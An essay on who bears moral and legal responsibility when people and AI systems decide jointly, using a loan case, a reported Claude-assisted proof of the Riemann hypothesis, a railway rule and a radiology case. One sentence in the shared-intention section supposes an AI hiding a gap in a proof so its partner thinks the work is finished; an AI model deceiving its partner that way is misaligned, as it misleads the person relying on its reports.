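# Who Bears Responsibility When a Human and an AI Decide Jointly

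## What it means to decide jointly, and to be responsible

People now make many decisions together with AI systems. The system proposes, ranks or plans, and a person approves, adapts or acts. A decision is joint when its content depends on contributions from both the person and the AI system, and neither settled it alone. When a joint decision harms somebody, philosophers and lawyers have to work out who should answer for it, using concepts developed for decisions made only by humans.

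In an invented case, a baker asks a small bank for 60,000 dollars to open a second shop. The bank's AI adviser, a language model with access to the baker's accounts, forecasts steady income and suggests lending the full sum. The loan officer has doubts because she knows the street is about to lose its bus stop, and she types this in. The adviser revises its forecast and proposes lending 45,000 dollars with the delivery van as security. She lengthens the repayment term, the adviser redraws the schedule, and she signs. Eight months later the baker defaults and the bank takes the van. The adviser had counted a one-off catering contract as regular income, and nothing on the officer's screen showed this.

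The officer and the AI adviser went back and forth until they had a plan. The officer would not have come up with these terms by herself, and the adviser first proposed a different loan. If the adviser had only returned a credit score and left the rest to her, it would have been a decision-support system, which ranks, scores or recommends while a person formally decides.

### Five senses of "responsible"

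The adviser's misreading and the officer's signature both contributed to the baker losing the van. This is causal responsibility, which alone settles little about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. She caused it, but blaming her may be a mistake if she had no reason to expect it. Young children also cause harm innocently.

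Someone is blameworthy only if their conduct was wrong and they are a fitting target of blame. Those who are blameworthy are often also liable to sanction, which is one reason philosophers have written far more about blame than about praise.

Answerability means owing an explanation. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener describes an answerable person as someone others can sensibly ask for the reasons behind her conduct, including the good she saw in it. She has to justify her part in what happened, not just report it as an eyewitness could. Kiener thinks people can owe this without having done anything wrong, and borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what he did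 and some assurance that he took care. Other philosophers disagree, including David Shoemaker, who holds that the driver is not answerable because the accident reflects no judgement of his. If Kiener is right, the loan officer owes the baker an explanation even if she handled the file perfectly.

Responsibility can also be a duty to do something in the future. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a software start-up that is responsible for complying with data-protection rules. In the same sense, the bank is responsible for testing how its adviser reads income, and for testing again once it learns of the error.

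Legal liability is exposure to damages or punishment, and it doesn't always accompany the other kinds of responsibility. Under strict liability, a court can order a defendant to pay regardless of the defendant's state of mind or proof of care. The bank might therefore owe the baker money even if nobody who works there did anything blameworthy.

### Control and knowledge

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes two classic conditions for blame: a person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have been aware of what she was doing. This awareness covers the act itself, its moral significance, its consequences and, on some accounts, the alternatives. In the entry's example, John presses a wall button that he mistakes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls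 and breaks an arm. John had control of his finger but didn't know what the button would do.

An AI partner can reduce the officer's control without removing it. She could always have refused to sign, but much of the plan came from the adviser, and she had no way to correct how it interprets accounts. If its record is better than hers, she also needs a reason to overrule it, and she may not have one. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe a radiologist who suspects cancer but defers to a demonstrably more accurate AI, and the patient dies. They ask what anyone should have expected of him if he had no way to find out why he and the AI disagreed. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the same behaviour less forgivingly, using the term "moral outsourcing" for decision-makers who lean on a seemingly objective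 recommendation to distance themselves from the ethical and legal consequences.

As for knowledge, the officer knew that she was approving a loan, that a default would hurt the baker, and that she could say no. She did not know that this forecast rested on a misread contract, though she presumably knew that the adviser gets some forecasts wrong. Philosophers have long disputed whether such general knowledge is enough for blame. Some, including Michael Zimmerman, require a belief that this particular kind of harm could follow, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt. With an opaque AI system, the general belief is often all that anyone can have, so it matters a good deal for blame which view is right.

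Ignorance excuses a person only if she is not to blame for being ignorant. The philosopher Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later, as when John throws away the manual on his first day at the gym. If the bank offered training on the adviser's weaknesses and the officer skipped it, her ignorance seems a much weaker excuse. Zimmerman and others hold that she is to blame only if she also knew at the time that skipping it was wrong, a condition that would excuse many people, with or without AI.

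### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, though nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary machines. The operator is responsible when a machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The manual marks the boundary because the manufacturer transfers control to the user by listing in it what the machine will do. For example, the user is at fault if a candle burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

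Machines that learn upset this division. Matthias describes a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a costly meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery, in ways no one could foresee. No one in the building told it to strand him, either. In such cases, Matthias wrote, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. Society could either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

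A human checker would not always help either. Some machines exist because no expert is available, and others are faster than their supervisor or have information the supervisor lacks. The loan officer has a mild form of this last problem, because she is available to check the adviser's recommendation but has not gone through the years of accounts that it has.

Matthias attributed much of the responsibility gap to machines that keep learning in use. A language model can create the same gap even if it does not learn in use. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) traces the gap to other features of such models, including hallucination (fluent invention of falsehoods) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It also traces the gap to the number of engineers, designers, providers and regulators who can each shift responsibility to someone else.

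Three years after Matthias, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar impasse by a different argument. Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and considered who could be blamed. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and in any case they could neither predict nor control the choices of a system that learns. The commander accepted a risk, as one does in firing artillery, but if the weapon really picks its own targets, punishing the commander means punishing someone for another's decision. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, and so concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Sparrow compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature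 to bear the responsibility themselves.

Sparrow granted that human approval of every strike would avoid the problem for a while. But he argued that a version of it returns when a fighter pilot fires based on icons that an AI has labelled friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but the AI has done most of the thinking behind it. This case is much closer to the loan officer's than the bombing is.

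### Is there really a gap?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the child-soldier comparison against Sparrow. They point out that nobody doubts Joseph Kony is responsible for killings by the children whom the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in central Africa. Giving someone a task beyond their competence is negligent, and whoever does so is responsible for the result. This argument is persuasive when the person in charge had reason to know of the incompetence, but less so when the system outperforms people on average and fails in a case nobody could have predicted.

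One can also deny the responsibility gap by tracing every outcome back to whoever chose to delegate. Lang and colleagues attribute this view to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. They accept it for a hospital that decides to allocate scarce resources by lottery and then lets software make the draw, because the decision was complete before the software was involved. They think the view fits badly when someone weighs her own judgement against the AI's to work out what to do.

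Kiener's denial is the boldest. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it. After a crash by a self-driving vehicle, that may be true of software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users all at once. The difficulty is then that too many people are responsible. But Kiener means answerability, while Matthias and Sparrow worried mostly about blame and punishment, so they can both be right about the same case. The officer, the bank and the adviser's developer may each owe the baker an account of what they did, even though none of them deserves blame and an explanation would not make up for the loss of the van.

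Some writers accept a gap and think we can live with it. Simpson and Müller themselves allow for a "blameworthiness gap". If a bridge built to a sensible standard collapses in rain that comes once in 300 years and people die, no one is at fault. Drugs are a closer match for AI. Suppose a malaria drug is meant to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. You can't tell from a single hallucinating patient whether it meets that standard; you need figures for everyone who took it. Likewise, one bad loan is little evidence about the bank's adviser. On this view, the moral questions are whether someone set an acceptable error rate and whether the risk falls fairly on those who bear it. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), goes further and welcomes some gaps, arguing that certain choices are tragic and carry a moral cost whichever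 way one decides.

The remaining proposal is that someone should volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest a "blank check", in which a senior officer or politician agrees in advance to answer for whatever the robots do, in return for holding a prestigious office. They concede that this resembles scapegoating and rely on informed consent to make it fair. Lang and colleagues would rather spread the responsibility, since hospitals, developers, and the people and companies they work with all adopted an opaque system knowing that it would sometimes fail. Hospitals and their staff would explain the AI's advice to patients and make amends for harm, while developers and their companies would anticipate errors and prevent repeats. The weakness of relying on volunteers is that no one may step forward. Lang and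 colleagues say that refusing would be wrong but not blameworthy, which leaves an injured person with very little basis for holding anyone responsible.

### Supervising an AI and working with one

In most of these cases a person launches or watches a machine. This arrangement is supervisory, meaning that the AI acts or proposes and a person can approve, stop or override it. In a collaborative arrangement, the person and the AI shape the options, the reasons and the plan together, each adjusting to the other. This doesn't settle whether they also share an intention, as two people carrying a sofa do. The bank could use either arrangement for its lending.

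| | Supervisory | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The bank fixes it before the AI starts | The officer brings one, and the exchange may change it |
| Who generates the options? | The AI; the officer sees a finished offer | Both, over several rounds |
| Who can stop the action? | The officer, at the approval step or with an off switch | The officer, at any point, by editing the plan or taking over |

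Real systems fall along a scale of user control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes five roles for the user: an operator directs everything, a collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, a consultant advises while the agent leads, an approver signs off on risky steps, and an observer can only monitor the agent or switch it off. It lists keeping approvals meaningful as an unsolved problem for the approver's role.

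The person can stop the action in both of the bank's arrangements, so that power alone does not distinguish them. What she knows when she has to decide matters more. According to Buddeberg, a human checker needs a proposal she can understand, familiarity with the system, a grasp of the moral and legal stakes, and enough time. A collaborator is more likely to have these because she helped build the plan. But she is a less independent check on it, because the adviser's forecast has already shaped her idea of a reasonable loan. It is therefore unclear whether "meaningful human control", a standard meant for supervisors, also suits partners.

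Lang and colleagues think the best reason to hold the radiologist responsible at all is that he took an active part in the decision, but that he should not bear all of the responsibility because he collaborated with the AI. Most people seem to judge the human more harshly. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI share moral responsibility as a team, people shift it towards the human. The paper is concerned with decisions such as lending approvals.

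### The AI's own share

Most current law treats an AI system as a product or tool with no liability of its own, so claims are brought against the people and companies behind it. Buddeberg reports that most philosophers take a similar view of moral responsibility, because they think AI systems lack freedom, higher-order intentions and the ability to act for reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies this view to language models and argues that we can judge their outputs right or wrong, but responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

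Some papers leave room for holding the AI itself responsible. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, starts from the fact that we hold companies responsible although they are not human. Courtenage excuses machines for now, because their designers fix the beliefs and desires they act on, much as a hidden manipulator might do to a person, but a machine with a loose enough design might lose that excuse. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues on more practical grounds that some autonomous agents may have no identifiable operator, so it would be useful to have ways of holding the AI itself to account, or an owner if one turns up. The baker doesn't need this, because the bank can be found and can pay.

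## The Riemann proof: can a person and an AI share an intention?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It limits how far the count of prime numbers up to a given size can stray from a smooth estimate. When a decision goes badly, the wish to find a culprit can affect how people describe it. This proof harmed nobody, so we can ask whether Alpöge and Claude acted together without also deciding whom to punish.

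### How they found the proof

Alpöge chose the problem and the approach. He had meant since his student days to attack the Riemann hypothesis eventually, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. The announcement's timeline begins on October 6 with a technique OpenAI had announced and ends on November 16. In the early weeks, Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a "toy setting", a simplified relative of the problem, and he guided the work to a real situation that resembled it.

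After that, the roles changed. An older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov settles a version of the hypothesis for a simpler kind of number system. It relies on an expression that vanishes several times at the same points, a property called multiplicity, which is hard to reproduce with whole numbers. The toy setting led Alpöge and Claude to consider linking constructions called theta lifts, each of which would mimic some multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain whose length was the square root of the range of numbers under study, or a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that there were tens of such moments and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

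Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, instead of publishing a paper in English (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). That is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. Within a day, independent mathematicians had confirmed that the steps were valid. Rubinstein, one of the people who checked the code, ran four tests, including one with a second, independently written checker, and found no errors (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

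Alpöge says he released the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Much of the later argument lies in an area he had never studied closely, and he based parts of his description on a summary by Claude. An expert who read the description told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code gave anyone a reason to take it seriously.

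Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, says that Alpöge "drove a deeply collaborative process" which current AI could not have completed by itself, rejecting the conclusion some people drew that the AI had solved the problem alone. The claim about current AI is hard to assess because nobody has tested whether an AI could complete the process alone. But the choice of route was clearly a joint decision. Alpöge would not have found the long chain of theta lifts by himself, at least not that autumn, and Claude was looking in that area because Alpöge had led it there.

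### Bratman's interlocking intentions

Two friends on a walk are doing something together, while two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not, even if each takes care not to bump into the other. Philosophers call whatever makes the difference a "shared intention". The most influential account is Michael Bratman's, which Blomberg and Hindriks summarize in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*. Bratman builds a shared intention out of individuals' ordinary intentions, so he does not need to assume that the partners form a group agent with judgments of its own.

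To share an intention, each partner must intend that they do the thing together, and that it come about partly through the other's intention. Alpöge intended to prove the hypothesis with Claude. Whether Claude intended it too depends on what an intention is. In Bratman's earlier work on individual planning, an intention settles what someone will do, prompts her to work out the means, and rules out options that conflict with it. Claude worked out means, but it is less clear that it had settled on anything. If Alpöge had said they were switching to fluid dynamics, Claude would presumably have dropped the Riemann hypothesis without complaint. But a junior employee might do the same, and we would still say she had intended to finish the first project.

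The part about the other's intention excludes force and deceit. As Blomberg and Hindriks point out, you can't share an intention to rob a bank with someone you plan to handcuff to the entrance. An AI would fail similarly if it hid a gap in an argument so that its partner would think the proof was finished. Nothing suggests that Claude did this, and Lean would have exposed the gap. But to meet Bratman's standard, Claude would also have had to aim at a proof that came partly from Alpöge's own efforts, and it is hard to say what evidence would distinguish this from simply treating his messages as input.

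Bratman also requires the partners to intend that their more detailed plans mesh, meaning that both can be carried out together. If you and I are painting a house and I plan to paint all of it red while you plan to paint all of it blue, our plans don't mesh. Alpöge's plan to carry over the ideas from the toy setting and Claude's plan for the chain did mesh, since they ended in a valid proof. By then Alpöge could not confirm this by reading the argument, but he could confirm it with Lean, because code whose parts don't fit together fails to compile. That seems good enough, since two builders who speak different languages can intend their work to fit by agreeing to follow the same drawings.

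Of Bratman's requirements, the case best meets mutual responsiveness, which means that each partner adjusts to what the other intends and does. Alpöge's toy setting shaped Claude's search, and Claude's suggestions changed Alpöge's idea of what the proof would need. Towards the end, Alpöge did most of the adjusting. But responsiveness alone does not make people partners, since a chess player also responds to every move of an opponent she is trying to beat.

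Finally, the partners' intentions must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows what the other intends, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Alpöge's shaky grasp of the later mathematics doesn't rule this out, because he only had to know about the plan to prove the hypothesis, which was written down in front of them both. If Claude can know things at all, it knew the plan too. Blomberg and Hindriks doubt that the condition is essential. They think two robbers could rob a bank together without common knowledge of each other's intentions.

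The pattern Bratman describes was therefore mostly present, but it consists of individual intentions, and it is uncertain whether Claude had any. If Claude's goal-directed processing counts as intending, then it and Alpöge probably shared an intention that autumn. If not, only Alpöge had an intention, and Claude was an extraordinarily good tool for carrying it out.

### What partners owe each other

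Margaret Gilbert also begins with two people walking, but focuses more on what happens when one of them draws ahead without a word. If they are walking together, the one left behind may call out to her companion to slow down, and he owes her an apology or an explanation. A stranger would owe her neither. Gilbert explains this difference by a joint commitment. The two have openly expressed their readiness to walk together, and from then on neither can cancel the commitment without the other's agreement. Each has obligations to the other and the standing to rebuke the other for breaking theirs.

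Claude drew ahead of Alpöge in almost this sense. He could have told it to slow down and explain itself, and it would have done so. That shows the request would have worked, but not that Claude owed it to him to comply, since a radio also gets quieter when someone turns the knob and has no obligation to.

It is even harder to find obligations that Alpöge owed Claude. He could have given up in late October without Claude's permission. A human co-author who had supplied the decisive steps would have had good reason to be angry if Alpöge had dropped the project or announced the result without asking. Before the announcement, Alpöge consulted Anthropic's leadership and a few mathematicians he trusted, and he took personal responsibility for not waiting longer, but there is no sign that anyone thought he needed Claude's consent. By Gilbert's standard, Alpöge and Claude were not proving the theorem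 together.

Training a model to object when its user abandons a project would not by itself give the model standing to rebuke the user. A person has that standing because someone owes her something. Anyone who thinks that AI systems may have morally important interests can reasonably leave open whether a user could owe a model something too. Meanwhile, a customer whose AI agent abandons a task halfway through can complain to the firm that sells it, because the firm does owe her something.

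Christopher Kutz requires much less of partners than Gilbert or Bratman. Kutz wanted to explain how individuals share responsibility for wrongs that thousands of people commit together, such as the firebombing of a city. Most participants in a bombing campaign have no say in the plan and may not care whether it succeeds. For Kutz, they need only a participatory intention, an intention to do their part in something collective. Blomberg and Hindriks quote a passage in which Kutz relaxes even this requirement and allows that people can act jointly if they "only know their actions are likely to contribute to its occurrence."

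Claude comes closer to meeting this standard. It only has to represent its work in some way as a contribution to a larger proof, and what it wrote fits that description. It doesn't need to be loyal to the project or care about Alpöge. But many others also meet the standard. The people who maintain Lean know that their software is likely to contribute to important proofs. Rubinstein has compiled a list of published results that the code uses, and some of the mathematicians behind them no doubt hoped that their work would one day help with the Riemann hypothesis. They deserve acknowledgement, but it would be odd to say that they proved the hypothesis with Alpöge in November. Kutz's idea suits complicity, meaning responsibility for contributing to a wrong that another agent carries out, better than it suits two partners working closely together.

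### Joint action with a simpler partner

Perhaps these theories expect too much because philosophers designed them for adult humans. Strasser and Wilby make this complaint in *The AI-Stance*, where they argue that some work with machines lies between using a tool and cooperating with a person. They argue against two philosophers who would rule this out.

Donald Davidson held that nobody can have a single belief or desire in isolation. To intend to pour a cup of coffee, you have to believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and many other things, and these beliefs must fit together logically. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals appear to take part in joint actions without such a web of beliefs. They also find it implausible that a child goes directly from having no intentions to having the full adult set.

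John Searle objects that mental states are biological, like digestion, so a computer can behave but never act. Defenders of joint action between humans and AI reply that the way living things achieve agency may be only one of several. This reply doesn't show that any machine has intentions, and they don't claim it does. They want to remove the assumption that no machine could have them, and then describe a minimal kind of joint action with separate, easier conditions for the artificial partner.

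Strasser and Wilby adapt an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished different stances for predicting what something will do. With an alarm clock, you assume it will work as its maker designed it to (the design stance). With a person, you assume she will do what makes sense given her beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Strasser and Wilby propose an "AI-stance" in between, in which a user assumes the system is rational within the domain it was designed for and expects that assumption to fail elsewhere. They had narrower systems than Claude in mind. A model that can negotiate a loan, write software and extend a proof in number theory has no obvious domain, so the AI-stance has become harder to distinguish from the intentional stance.

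Even a minimal partner must meet some conditions. Strasser and Wilby describe two people making hollandaise sauce, one of them at gunpoint. Bratman was right that both partners must intend the end, so these two are not really collaborating. Nobody threatened Claude, but Anthropic trained it to help with what people ask. It is an open question whether having a disposition that someone else instilled amounts to having an end or only to serving one.

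Critics can accept everything about Claude's behaviour and still deny that responding well is the same as intending. A satnav recalculates the route whenever the driver misses a turn, but nobody thinks it wants to arrive. One version of this objection rests on having a stake in what one intends, not on consciousness or biology. A person who intends something is being inconsistent if she abandons it for no reason, and she minds if it fails. David Holmes, a mathematician who helped write a declaration on AI in mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that authors have traditionally been people who would be embarrassed if someone found a mistake in their work. As far as anyone can tell, Claude had nothing to lose if the proof turned out to be wrong.

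A defender of the minimal view can point to toddlers again. A two-year-old who helps her father build a tower of blocks may lose interest at any moment and feel no guilt, yet surely they were building it together. I accept this as a point about acting together, but it doesn't make the partner responsible, since nobody would blame the toddler if the tower fell and hurt someone. Strasser and Wilby agree that it makes little sense to blame a computer for breaking down mid-task, and they want an asymmetric account of responsibility to go with their asymmetric account of joint action.

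### Who was in charge

Since the question of the machine's mind is so hard to settle, one could look instead at who runs the collaboration. Sven Nyholm, one of the philosophers behind the case of the radiologist who defers to an AI, took this approach in 2018 in work on self-driving cars and military robots. Nyholm credited such machines with a limited kind of agency, but argued that they exercise it under the direction of people, who set the goals, supervise the machines, and can stop them or change how they work. Responsibility therefore belongs to those people, even when the machine does most of the work.

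Much of this description fits the proof. Alpöge set the goal, chose the approach and could have stopped at any time. Marcus quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, as saying that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". The description begins to fail on supervision, because someone who can't follow an argument can't notice when it has gone wrong. In the last stretch, Alpöge directed Claude roughly as a client directs an architect, by saying what he wanted and relying on an inspector to approve the building.

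Lean, an extremely reliable program, checked the proof. Hardly any other joint decision has such a checker. The loan officer who worked out the baker's terms with an AI adviser could not run a program to certify that the baker would repay. Even Lean only checks that a proof establishes the statement as written. A person still has to confirm that the statement means what it should, which is why Rubinstein's report explains how the five theorems in the code correspond to the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation.

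Nyholm's view can still hold when an AI takes the lead, as long as the person can test the result without understanding how the AI reached it. If she can't test it, her direction amounts to little more than starting the work and being able to stop it. She may still be answerable for the outcome, but that would be because she chose to rely on something she couldn't check.

Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, would set a stricter limit. Parks thinks AI should work like a prosthesis, and observes that an artificial leg is valuable because it lets a person walk, not because it can walk by itself. The worry is that no one will be left who can explain a decision, apologise for it or repair the damage. On the Riemann proof, Claude did get some distance ahead of its user, but a person still took responsibility for the result. People who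 fall behind an AI partner can still answer for what it does, though explaining it becomes much harder.

### When one partner cannot be blamed

Many people would reason that two partners who did something together are both responsible for it. Blomberg and Hindriks examine this inference by comparing two robberies. In the first, two robbers agree to rob a bank, and one threatens the tellers while the other takes jewellery and phones from the customers. In the second, two robbers have separately planned these same crimes, but neither dares to act alone. Each has worked out the other's plan and sees that both would be safer if they struck at the same time. Without ever speaking to each other, one walks in and threatens the tellers, and the other follows and robs the customers.

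Only the robbers who made an agreement share an intention. But Blomberg and Hindriks hold that in both cases each robber is responsible for everything stolen, because each knew how the two crimes depended on each other and went ahead. Sharing an intention is enough to make people collectively responsible, but it isn't necessary, because what each party knew and controlled can also make them responsible. The philosophers' disagreement about whether Claude shared Alpöge's intention may therefore matter less for responsibility than it appears to.

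Blomberg and Hindriks think that a shared intention usually adds to the blame for wrongdoing. Each partner intends the other's bad intention to succeed and is therefore involved in the other's will, which normally reflects badly on their own. They admit that this intuition is not very strong, and that some people to whom they presented the two robberies did not share it. If an AI has no will, someone who plans a fraud with its help cannot be involved in its will, so she would escape this additional blame but still bear all the blame for planning the fraud.

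Blomberg and Hindriks also reject what they call the "pie model", in which a bad outcome comes with a fixed amount of blame for the participants to divide. Suppose I bring about some harm with several accomplices, and then suppose advanced robotic devices take their place while my own intention and contribution stay the same. They see no reason why I should be any more or less to blame. Their point was about human accomplices, but it applies directly to people who work with AI. Working with an AI does not reduce a person's blame, and the AI's inability to take a share does not increase it.

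The argument depends on keeping her contribution fixed, but real AI systems usually change what people know, what they can check and how much of the work they do themselves. In an invented case, an engineer and an AI design a signalling rule for a railway and prove in Lean that it never allows two trains onto the same stretch of track. The AI writes the definition of "stretch of track" and leaves out a siding. The engineer approves the definition without noticing, and two trains collide at the siding. The AI can't be blamed for the omission, although a human colleague who had made it through carelessness would be.

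One answer is that the engineer bears all the responsibility. Mathematicians and scientists have been moving towards a similar rule for their own work. The Leiden Declaration, which Holmes helped to write and thousands of people have signed, states that credit and responsibility belong to humans. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that tools capable of independent research cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. Pennock adds that scientists who use these tools must supervise them carefully, disclose what the tools contributed, and answer questions from colleagues and the public.

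This works well for answerability. The injured passengers would know whom to ask, and the engineer could not avoid their questions by saying that the AI wrote the definition. But the rule is too harsh when applied to blame. If she read the definition carefully, tested it on several layouts, and missed an omission that most competent engineers would have missed, she lacked the knowledge that blame requires, even though there is no one else to blame.

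Another answer is that she bears only part of the responsibility, as Lang and colleagues said of the radiologist. This captures the feeling that she did not cause the collision alone. But if "part" means what remains after subtracting the AI's share, this answer depends on the pie model. Say she had ignored an email warning her to check the sidings. She would hardly be less to blame because an AI, rather than she, had typed the faulty definition. It makes more sense to say that she is less blameworthy whenever the AI made the danger harder for her to see, just as she would be if a respected textbook had misled her. The railway and the AI's developer may also be blameworthy for their own conduct, perhaps for failing to test the system on real track layouts, but that would not reduce her blame.

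The remaining possibility is that some of the responsibility belongs to nobody. I think such a gap can arise even though we have rejected the pie model and its fixed amount of blame, because a responsibility gap is the lack of a blameworthy agent rather than a leftover share of blame. If the engineer was careful in both collisions, passengers injured in the one caused by the careless colleague can blame the colleague. Passengers with identical injuries from the collision caused by the AI may have no one to blame, if the railway and the developer also took proper care.

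If the engineer was careless, however, there is no such gap, since the passengers can blame her in full. The answer depends mainly on how well she and the organisations around her did their own work, and very little on whether she and the AI shared an intention.

### Credit

Blomberg and Hindriks think their argument about blame also applies to praise for doing the right thing together, which is plausible for moral praise. If two people rescue a swimmer, neither deserves only half the gratitude that a single rescuer would get. But the credit mathematicians give each other is mostly for skill. Claude found steps that Alpöge would otherwise have had to find, so those steps are weaker evidence of his ability than if he had worked alone. His achievement is still enormous, but smaller than a solo proof would have been.

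Blame does not shrink as easily as credit, since people can deserve it for doing nothing. Someone who types one request into a chatbot and posts the resulting proof without reading it deserves very little credit if it is right, but a good deal of blame for not checking if it is wrong and others rely on it. In 2023 Nyholm and a large group of co-authors argued that generative AI makes this "credit–blame asymmetry" common, with users getting less of the credit for good results while remaining open to blame for bad ones.

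An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, by drawing on substantial mathematics by humans. Quanta Magazine reports that the Fields medalist Tim Gowers nevertheless did not think any human should get credit for the solution itself. Even if no human gets credit, OpenAI still has to answer for the paper.

Another difference is that people can admire things they could never hold responsible. Alpöge wrote that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled", and people say similar things about racehorses. Someone might be annoyed with a horse for losing, but it makes no sense to blame it. So mathematicians' warm praise for an AI's work is not evidence that the AI could be to blame for a disaster.

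The companies credit such results differently. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has signed its recent mathematical papers as "OpenAI" because, a spokesperson said, the work came from everyone at the company. Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. Researchers at Google DeepMind still sign with their own names. Listing Claude is arguably the most candid option about where the ideas came from, but also the least useful to a reader who finds a mistake and wants someone to take responsibility for it.

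Holmes thinks the difficulty comes from how much the word "author" has traditionally covered. An author had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for it, could answer questions about it, and expected others to judge her ability by it. In *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, Bjerre (2026) would require only that an author can answer for the text, even if much of it began elsewhere. Bjerre was responding to Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, who had told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg on television that he had not written his own autobiography, because he had used AI. Bjerre thinks AI becomes a problem when it erodes people's ability to understand, evaluate, redirect and answer for the work.

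By this test, Alpöge's authorship was incomplete on the day of the announcement. He had redirected the work many times and could show that the proof was correct, but he could not yet explain all of it. He has promised to learn the argument and write it up properly. Others are also trying to explain it. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide, which still relies on thirteen assumptions that it does not prove. Alpöge can become more fully the author of the proof over the coming months as he learns the argument. Later learning does not change blame in this way. If the engineer studies track layouts after the collision, she will be better able to explain what happened, but she will be no more or less to blame for it.

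Hexagon, a new website for mathematical papers, already separates responsibility from credit. Someone must take responsibility for each paper, often under the words "Contributed by", and disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

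## A radiologist and an AI read the same scan

Many hospitals now run AI systems that mark suspicious areas on X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. The radiologist sees the marks, makes up her own mind and signs the report. Doctors have no equivalent of Lean to check who is right when she and the AI disagree, and she may have to decide before any further test could show it.

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with sudden weakness in one arm. A clot-dissolving drug could save him from disability if a clot is blocking an artery in his brain, but it could seriously harm him if his brain is bleeding. He has a small bleed. A radiologist and an AI both examine his CT scan, the stroke team gives him the drug, and he suffers permanent brain damage.

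### Four ways to miss a bleed

Perhaps the scan looked normal to the radiologist and the AI agreed. If she read it carefully, she had no reason to do more, and she is not to blame. The AI's agreement suggests that the bleed was hard to see but doesn't prove it, because AI systems and people fail on different images. Lang and colleagues mention a Google system for reading mammograms that beat American radiologists on average, yet missed a cancer that all six radiologists in the test found. If she skimmed the scan because she expected the AI to catch any bleed, she is to blame for skimming it.

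Now suppose the AI marked the bleed and she dismissed the mark. She knew where to look, and she could have enlarged that part of the image or called a colleague. Her blame depends on why she overrode the AI. If she sees forty false marks a week, inspected this one and took it for another, she made an ordinary mistake. If she dismissed it without looking, she was careless, and would have been just as careless if the mark had been false.

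In another version, the radiologist suspected a bleed but deferred to the AI, which called the scan normal. Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who defers in the same way after the AI was right in several earlier disagreements, and they doubt that anyone could have expected more of him. But the AI's better record only makes it more likely to be right. If it is right in nine disagreements out of ten, there is still a one-in-ten chance that the man is bleeding, and the stroke team would want to know that before injecting him. She could have told them, and she can be blamed if she didn't. Lang and colleagues consider a similar remedy, in which a second doctor breaks the tie, but object that this doctor may share the first one's biases. That is a fair objection to a second opinion, but a weaker one to a repeat scan or a biopsy, which would produce new evidence.

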